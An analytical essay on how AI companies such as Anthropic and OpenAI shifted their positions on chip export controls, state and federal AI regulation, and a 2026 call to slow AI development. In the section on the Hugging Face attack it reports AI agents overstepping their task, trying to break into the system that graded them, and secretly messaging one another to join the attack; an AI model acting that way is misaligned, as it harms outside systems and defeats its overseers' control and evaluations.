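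Anthropic asked for strict controls throughout. When the White House published its Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic welcomed most of it but called such controls a crucial next step. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so he was criticizing an investor's sales as well as the president's policy. In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper urging the United States not to "make it easier" for China to catch up. Simple accommodation cannot explain this record. Commercial interest explains why Anthropic asked for controls, but not why it kept asking at the risk of offending the White House and Nvidia, its supplier and investor.

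OpenAI's position is less clear. In March 2025 Lehane endorsed strict controls on China. In August, a month after the reversal on the H20, Altman told reporters that he was worried about China but that his instinct was that export controls did not work. The change suited the administration's new policy, but Altman may also have been expressing a practical doubt that many experts share. His remark also did not formally replace the March submission.

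The companies also disagreed about the Gulf states, which had money and cheap energy for data centres. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi with local and American partners. Lehane had made the argument in March, writing that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting to be invested in AI and would go to projects backed by China if America was slow. His test for the first tier was how a country used AI rather than how it chose its rulers, so a monarchy could qualify.

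Anthropic warned in its submission against moving models to authoritarian countries that offered cheap energy, citing articles about the Middle East. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that a country with "divided loyalties" could take over a data centre and side with China. Four months later he told his staff that Anthropic would seek Gulf investment. The two positions can be reconciled, though awkwardly, because taking a government's money does not give it chips.

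Among the five companies, fear of China does not correlate with opposition to regulation. Anthropic acted most consistently with that fear on chip exports, yet it opposed the moratorium on state laws and endorsed SB 53. Google asked for no new limits on China but wanted state laws overridden. If the China argument were the main reason for opposing regulation, Anthropic should have opposed regulation too. Five companies are too few to prove a pattern, but Anthropic did not conclude from its fear of China that it should oppose these state laws.

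### Abiri's critique

The China argument may be wrong whether or not the companies believed it. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety oversight now to win the race. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers substantially, and arriving first makes a country safer despite the risks it took.

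On the first assumption, Abiri argues that AI spreads too fast for a lead to last. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (pieces of words). Researchers change jobs and publish their methods, and companies release or lose control of their models. DeepSeek built R1 despite American limits on chip exports.

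Abiri points out that China regulates AI too. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment before offering a generative model to the public, and Baidu's Ernie Bot waited about six months for one. Good rules can also save time. After Congress let the US drug regulator charge companies fees and set deadlines for its reviews, the median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9.

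Abiri argues that racing without safeguards spreads dangerous abilities to everyone, including the rival. If the lead lasts only months, a country accepts permanent risks for a temporary advantage.

The critique is most persuasive against the claim that China would face no rules. But Chinese rules mainly control what models may say to the public, including about politics, and Chinese regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from their draft. A developer could follow these rules and still build a model that helps people make weapons. Abiri's evidence on delay is weaker. Drug reviews became faster partly because the regulator got more money, and they still took most of a year. An AI company would go through several generations of models in that time. Abiri also concedes that bad rules can be very expensive, as American banking rules were for small banks.

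A defender of the China argument can also use Abiri's best evidence to support it. If dangerous abilities spread within months, American safety rules delay the danger only by months, because a developer elsewhere will soon release a similar model without the safeguards. Rapid diffusion therefore reduces the value of unilateral regulation as well as the value of a lead. Such rules can still prevent accidents at the companies where they are most likely to happen first, and a few months may be enough to fix the software that a new model could attack.

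A temporary lead may also matter more than Abiri allows. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the next ten years were critical and that whoever dominated AI would have "military and economic dominance everywhere". If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months at the right moment could grow. This is the best answer to Abiri, but it depends on predicting when that moment will come. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* notes that in his January 2025 essay Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026–2027, whereas Anthropic's 2026 paper puts the decisive date at 2028. Because the predicted date has moved, it is a poor reason to postpone rules until then.

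### How large the gap is

Abiri takes the early figures from Stanford University's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Both measures probably exaggerate how fast China was catching up. When the best models approach full marks on an exam, the gap has to shrink, even if the models still differ greatly on harder tasks.

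Gaps measured in time are more useful for policy. Abiri describes R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, as comparable to OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024 and released the full version in December, so by that comparison DeepSeek was between six weeks and four months behind. This estimate is weak because it relies on one model. American companies may also have had stronger unreleased models, which would make their lead longer.

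R1 put China ahead in open models. Ion Stoica had predicted in 2024 that foreign open models would overtake American ones within a year if SB 1047 passed. Newsom vetoed the bill and Chinese models took the lead anyway, so such safety rules cannot have been the cause. China's lead does help companies that want support for American open models. One of them, Microsoft (2026), argued in an August letter that national leadership would be determined by an open ecosystem and "not by one frontier AI model".

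A gap of a few months is smaller than the difference in computing power would suggest. Amodei estimated in 2025 that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fourfold each year. At that rate, costs fall tenfold in about 20 months, so a country with a tenth of the computing power should be about 20 months behind. Abiri cites an estimate that America had about ten times China's AI computing capacity in 2025, and in May 2026 Anthropic still called the democracies' lead in computing power "substantial". A gap of four months or less would imply that Chinese developers use their chips very efficiently, get more of them than the controls are meant to allow, or learn a lot from American models.

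These possibilities matter when estimating how much a rule would reduce the American lead. Suppose a law delays each new American model by 60 days and China does not slow down. The delay would remove half of a four-month lead, but only a sixth of a twelve-month one. Because the delay is the same for every model, the lead would shrink once and then stay at its new size. A rule that slowed research itself by 10% would keep shrinking the lead by about 1.2 months every year, eliminating a four-month lead in a little over three years.

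But if Chinese developers progress mainly by learning from American models, delaying the release of those models would slow Chinese developers too, and the lead would shrink by less. A narrow gap therefore does not by itself show that America must go without safety rules. If the gap is wide, the argument against rules is weak however China progresses, and stricter chip controls could give regulators more time. Amodei later drew this link explicitly, treating the size of the American lead as the limit on how far American developers could slow down.

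## The 2026 reversal as a test

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development, and by that evening Musk, Altman and Hassabis had agreed with him. Explanations based on the companies' conduct in 2025 were made to fit that conduct, so the events of 2026 are a harder test of them. For example, if OpenAI had asked for fewer rules mainly to please Trump, Altman would probably not have backed a slowdown that Trump opposed.

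| Date in 2026 | Events and government action | What companies and their staff asked for |
|---|---|---|
| By June | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finds thousands of serious software flaws | — |
| May | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share early models with the government | — |
| Early June | Trump signs an order on voluntary testing | Altman lobbies against pre-approval |
| 10 June | — | Amodei asks for compulsory tests and a power to block releases |
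| 12 June | Export controls force Anthropic to withdraw two models | By 27 June: executives ask for formal rules |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 28 July: employees ask for the means to pace AI |
| 12–13 September | Trump rejects a slowdown | Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis back one |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | — |
| October | — | Anthropic's draft bill leaks |
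| November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Amodei outlines a law; Altman and Brockman call for shared standards |

### From voluntary tests to a call for a slowdown

Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had found flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that an attacker could use the same ability. The administration had meanwhile begun to look at models before release. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes agreements for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the renamed US AI Safety Institute) to evaluate early versions. In a June order, Trump asked companies to submit models for up to 30 days of testing before full release, but did not require them to.

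Days later, Altman went to Washington and asked lawmakers to reject compulsory sign-off and to pay for more government scientists who understood cybersecurity and biological weapons. After their meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "light touch", Stanciuc reported. A draft bill in circulation, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

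Amodei's requests of 10 June went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. He wanted compulsory tests for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and AI that automates AI research. He also wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release. Anthropic's accompanying framework covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, if their developers earned enough, or spent enough on AI.

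Two days later Anthropic had to withdraw its best models under a government order. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* traces the order to Amazon, which had warned that users could get around the models' safeguards. Officials and companies had never agreed how serious such a weakness had to be before the government stepped in. OpenAI then negotiated with officials over the release of its new model, GPT-5.6. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of the month, executives were telling Politico that this improvised system did more damage than anything Biden had proposed.

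In July OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways to deliberately limit how fast AI models improve.

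In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Developers in democracies would then agree on standards and limits, and governments would later seek agreements with authoritarian states. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, Altman agreed an hour and a half later, and Hassabis followed in the evening. Musk's support was less of a departure than Berkowitz suggests, because he had signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause.

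### Defying the president

The executives could not have misjudged Trump's views. On 10 September, two days before the essay, he had dismissed fears that AI could wipe out humanity (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 13 September he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" and blamed "negative forces" for raising things he said would not happen. A day later he called the executives' concerns a hoax (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

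The accommodation explanation predicts that a company will yield when the administration objects, or avoid provoking an objection. Four chief executives did the opposite, so pleasing Trump cannot have been their main reason that day. But they took different risks. Amodei went first, and his company was already in court with the Pentagon. Hassabis spoke nine hours later, after three rivals had committed themselves. Trump could hardly punish all four without harming the American lead he wanted to protect.

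Accommodation better explains why companies asked for compulsory testing. The administration had revoked Biden's reporting requirements, but by the summer of 2026 it was negotiating over individual models. Axios concluded that companies needed to keep the government happy and had Anthropic's recent experience in mind. The day after OpenAI announced the wide release of GPT-5.6, Altman called the talks over the model "a very productive process" on CNBC. A company that wanted to please this administration could ask for legally required tests without challenging what officials were already doing, but it could not ask for slower progress.

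Congress was also a growing source of pressure. The midterm elections were seven weeks away, and some legislators were begging Johnson to keep the House in session to act on AI. Executives may have been courting the people who would soon hold power rather than accommodating the administration. This explanation also has a weakness, because Trump would still control export licences and federal contracts for more than two years, whoever won Congress.

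The open disagreement with Trump lasted less than three weeks. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its contents as voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

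Accommodation could explain why the companies signed, but Trump had also changed his position. The accord called for outside evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan. By early December, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Defying Trump therefore turned out to have few consequences, at least on evaluators. The executives could not have counted on that on 12 September, so their statements are still stronger evidence of their motives than the outcome suggests.

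### The attack and the acceleration

Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slowdown. The first was that AI had been improving "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents hit targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. They did little damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

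Both reasons fit the belief explanation, which predicts that companies will change their requests after new evidence about risk. But they explain only part of what Anthropic asked for that year. Amodei had called for binding tests in June, before the attack and before most of the acceleration he described. The summer's events can explain why he wanted slower progress, but he must have had other reasons for wanting a power to block releases.

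He also had to explain why he was asking for a slowdown only now. Slowing down in 2023 would have made "little sense", he wrote, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. In 2026, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His view of a 2023 slowdown seems to conflict with his testimony that year that a substantial slowdown might be "a necessary outcome" of strict standards. The two statements are compatible if he then saw delay as a drawback of safety tests and now sees it as useful in itself.

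OpenAI had even better evidence than Anthropic, because the agents were its own. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist had said that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed. The employees' letter in July suggests that many people inside the companies were worried before their chief executives spoke. Employees who own shares have a financial reason to keep quiet, so their letter supports the belief explanation more strongly than a chief executive's post does.

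On 29 September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This complicates the account, because if new information about risk had changed the executives' position, those warnings should have had some effect. Perhaps the executives did not believe the warnings until the attack confirmed them. But the attack also made the danger public, so the company could have responded to the publicity without changing its view of the danger.

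### Sacks, Karpf and the commercial readings

Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. The economic model of self-regulation predicts that companies will offer to restrain themselves when they face this kind of threat. It does not obviously predict that they will also ask for a law, unless they think one is coming anyway and want to influence its contents.

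Companies also wanted rules they could read. In early August the White House called the main developers to a meeting to try to clear up confusion about the testing regime. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the rules were secret. This secrecy strengthened the commercial case for a law with fixed tests and deadlines.

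Sacks again accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. His better argument, which did not depend on motives, was that a company frightened by its unreleased models can slow down by itself. He told such companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he said, everyone would know that the call was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". He also pointed out that a company whose product enables a destructive cyberattack faces enormous liability.

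Altman accepted part of this argument. He said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei would reply to the rest that a company slowing down alone loses its lead, while the most dangerous models arrive about as soon as they would have anyway. A coordinated slowdown avoids this problem and also preserves Anthropic's position, which is what Sacks objected to.

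The liability point is weaker than Sacks seems to think. A company fears being sued for a catastrophic cyberattack only if it believes its models could cause one. A company that supports a slowdown for this reason is acting on both self-interest and a belief about risk, so its motive doesn't favor the commercial explanation over the belief explanation.

Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei means what he writes but does not trust him to act on it when money is at stake. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which already follows many of the testing practices it wants the government to impose on others. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

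Karpf's weakest claim is that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had asked three months earlier for the government to have the power to block releases, and in September he called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies. Karpf's strongest point is that banks tolerate supervisors in their offices because the law requires it and regulators can fine them. Without a similar threat to AI companies, he expects embedded evaluators to become like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

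### China as a limit on slowing down

Trump and Sacks cited China as a reason not to slow down at all. Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down, but by no more than their lead, or projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He therefore wanted to hold talks with China and keep limits on chip exports.

His list of possible agreements ran from feasible to very difficult. Countries might first ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. He compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. By November the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

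The September statements count against the view that fear of China decided OpenAI's position in 2025. That year, Lehane argued that even separate state rules would handicap American developers. In September, Altman supported slowing American development itself, although no Chinese company had promised to do the same and the gap was still only months. He may have come to fear OpenAI's own models more than Chinese competition, but that would mean the China argument was only one consideration among several, which a large enough risk could outweigh.

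Amodei's version has a different problem, because nobody knows exactly how large the lead is. A company that dislikes a particular delay can always argue that the lead is too small to allow it. Preventing this requires a measure of the lead that the companies do not choose themselves.

### What changed for Altman between June and September

Altman's requests over three years involve separate questions, and he changed his answers to them at different times.

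| Question | May 2023 | May 2025 | May–June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the law require tests before release? | Yes | No such request | Wants government testing funded | Yes |
| Should outsiders check the company? | Yes | No such request | Yes, in Illinois | Yes |
| Should a release need an agency's permission? | Yes, for systems near AGI | No: "disastrous" | No | Unclear |

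The last row matters most for deciding whether Altman reversed himself. On 12 September he agreed on the need to pace AI, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and welcomed a "federal framework" of safety standards. In *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Kanchwala reports that Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. OpenAI had also asked Congress that month for evaluation gates before release. All of this is consistent with opposing a law that would let officials refuse permission. Altman reversed his position on whether safety duties should be compulsory, but probably not on pre-approval.

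Four things had happened since June. His company's agents had attacked an outside business. He had negotiated with officials over GPT-5.6 in a process that resembled pre-approval in practice, although the White House denied having approved or disapproved the release. Congress had become interested in AI shortly before an election. And Amodei had published a proposal that his company would find awkward to reject so soon after its own accident.

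The attack, the obvious candidate for the cause of the reversal, supports two explanations about equally. After it, Altman had new evidence of danger, and OpenAI had new legal exposure and a damaged reputation. The negotiations favour the commercial explanation more clearly. In early June, a law requiring tests would have added a burden to a voluntary system. By September the voluntary system had become demanding, so a law with known steps would have burdened OpenAI less by comparison.

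None of the four can explain why the change began, because OpenAI had already endorsed mandatory audits in Illinois in May. The summer's events more likely sped up Altman's shift toward a position that OpenAI had already begun to adopt for several reasons, one of which was that Lehane wanted state laws to match.

### What the companies gave up

A company can promise to slow down at no immediate cost, but letting in outside evaluators, postponing a share sale or actually slowing down can be expensive.

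Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies. In October it announced that six METR staff had employee-like access, and that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports. OpenAI reached agreements with four outside organisations in November. Companies take a real risk when they let outsiders publish unwelcome findings. Karpf doubts that the arrangement will last, because evaluators who earn a fraction of what the staff around them earn will want to join the company. A company can also end access it granted voluntarily when the findings become too embarrassing. The first real evidence will be how a company responds to a damaging report.

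OpenAI's decision to postpone its public offering looks more costly, because employees and early investors would have to wait longer to sell their shares on the open market. Altman announced it in an interview with Fortune on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, so he was not copying a rival. He said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

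OpenAI was not giving up much capital, though. By the end of the month it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in June. A public offering would also have required the company to describe the attack on Hugging Face, and any ignored warnings that mattered to investors, in a document that shareholders could sue over. The postponement is therefore consistent with wanting time for safety work and with wanting to delay awkward disclosures.

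*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went ahead with its own offering in November, at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. On this measure, Karpf's criticism held up, because the company with the more consistent record of asking for rules made the less cautious choice, although selling shares does not by itself make models more dangerous.

Actual slowing would be the best evidence, and there was none by early November. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. OpenAI published similar but less alarming evidence about itself later that month. If Sacks's dare is the test, neither company had passed it yet.

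A defender could object that the comparison is with the previous year, not with what would have happened without the September promises, and that most of the acceleration may have come before those promises. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has since adopted a 14-day version of a speed limit on AI that helps to build the next AI. Amodei has suggested that a law could require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help build its successor.

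A 14-day wait between models would slow a company far less than a 90-day wait. Suppose a company needed 182 days for each major model last year and now works twice as fast, so it needs 91. If all work stopped for 14 days between models, each would take 105 days, and the company would still be moving 1.7 times as fast as last year. A 90-day stop would bring the total to 181 days and cancel almost all of the speedup. Both figures overstate the effect, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait. Anthropic's present limit is therefore a small sacrifice. The law Amodei proposes would be a much larger one, and it would also bind his rivals.

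### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's private lobbying is another check on its public statements. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill the company had been showing members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

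The procedure for blocking a model was also demanding, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that would give no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm to the model's developer and users from blocking it, but Nathan Calvin of Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies they checked could pay them.

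An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the company's June framework, but the two are hard to reconcile. In June Anthropic wanted the government to have more power to block models than existing law gave it, and opposed preempting state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as its framework. The draft bill would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, and Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, concluded that the company's business interests had won out over its stated fears.

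Anthropic had an unusual reason to fear government discretion. The government had withdrawn Anthropic's models at short notice in June, and a judge had ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally retaliated against the company. A company could believe AI was very dangerous and still want a court to check such an administration's decisions. Hashim also praises parts of the draft, including its provisions on security and automated AI research. But the safeguards would have protected every developer from every future administration, including one that correctly judged a model to be dangerous.

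Advocates of stricter rules reacted angrily, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on preemption was "not precise enough". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise it. The episode is some of the better evidence for commercial pressure on Anthropic's policy, because the company wrote the draft for lawmakers, not the public. A company with a commercial motive would want a law that set fixed limits on what officials can do, and the draft did this. Anthropic may also have been guessing what a Republican Congress would pass, as it had with transparency laws.

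### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Later that month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require developers to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also cap how fast AI could build its own successors and pace frontier development more generally. The outline was more ambitious than the October draft, but Amodei still opposed a pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

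Anthropic's requests grew after power shifted towards people who wanted stricter rules. If OpenAI had done this, critics would probably have called it accommodation, and Anthropic's change warrants the same suspicion. The backlash against the draft could also explain the change, as could the evidence of acceleration at both companies that emerged in November. Amodei had also asked for pacing in September, when he could not know who would win.

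*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported on 1 December that Amodei's proposals had met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Yet legislators were by then writing similar ideas into bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with sponsors from both parties, would let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

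On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards and wrote that there was reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they also argued for continuing to build smarter AI. The statement gives OpenAI's broad aim, but Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a more specific test. It would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, much as Altman proposed in 2023 and rejected in 2025. OpenAI's lobbying on that bill will be better evidence of Altman's position on licences than any of his statements in September.

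### What 2026 can reveal about 2025

Evidence from 2026 bears on a company's motives in 2025 only if those motives lasted. Suppose OpenAI's main driver in 2025 was either accommodation or belief, and that in 2026 a company driven by accommodation had a 5% chance of backing the slowdown, while one driven by belief had a 50% chance. If OpenAI's driver certainly stayed the same, Altman's statement favours belief as the explanation for 2025 by ten to one. If there is only a 50% chance that it stayed the same, and either driver was otherwise equally likely in 2026, the chance of backing the slowdown becomes about 16% given accommodation in 2025 and 39% given belief, and the ratio falls to 2.4 to one. If the driver in 2026 was unrelated to the driver in 2025, the statement is no evidence about 2025.

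In May 2025 the administration could offer OpenAI help with data centres and was not threatening any AI developer's models. By September 2026 it had shown that it could take a model off the market. A company might well please the president while doing so brings favours, and stop when silence no longer protects it. Altman's defiance therefore rules out accommodation as a fixed habit, but accommodation could still explain what he told the Senate in 2025.

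The belief explanation has the opposite problem. The attack on Hugging Face can explain why Altman's fears might have grown in 2026, but nothing comparable explains why they would have shrunk before 2025, and his public statements give little sign that they did. He could have doubted for a time that regulation would work, then changed his mind, particularly after seeing the alternative, but he has not said so. Amodei, by contrast, has explained why his earlier requests were modest, though only after he had begun asking for more.

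Of the four explanations, only commercial interest can explain both reversals without a change of motive. In 2025 a federal approval process would have delayed OpenAI's products, and the alternative was light regulation. In 2026 the alternative was unpredictable controls, liability for accidents and perhaps a harsher law. OpenAI could therefore sensibly oppose compulsory rules in 2025 and ask for them in 2026. This explanation would be more convincing if someone had used it to predict the second reversal. It also doesn't easily explain the call for slower development, which threatens revenue in a way that clear testing rules do not, unless OpenAI expected the slowdown to remain mostly a promise.
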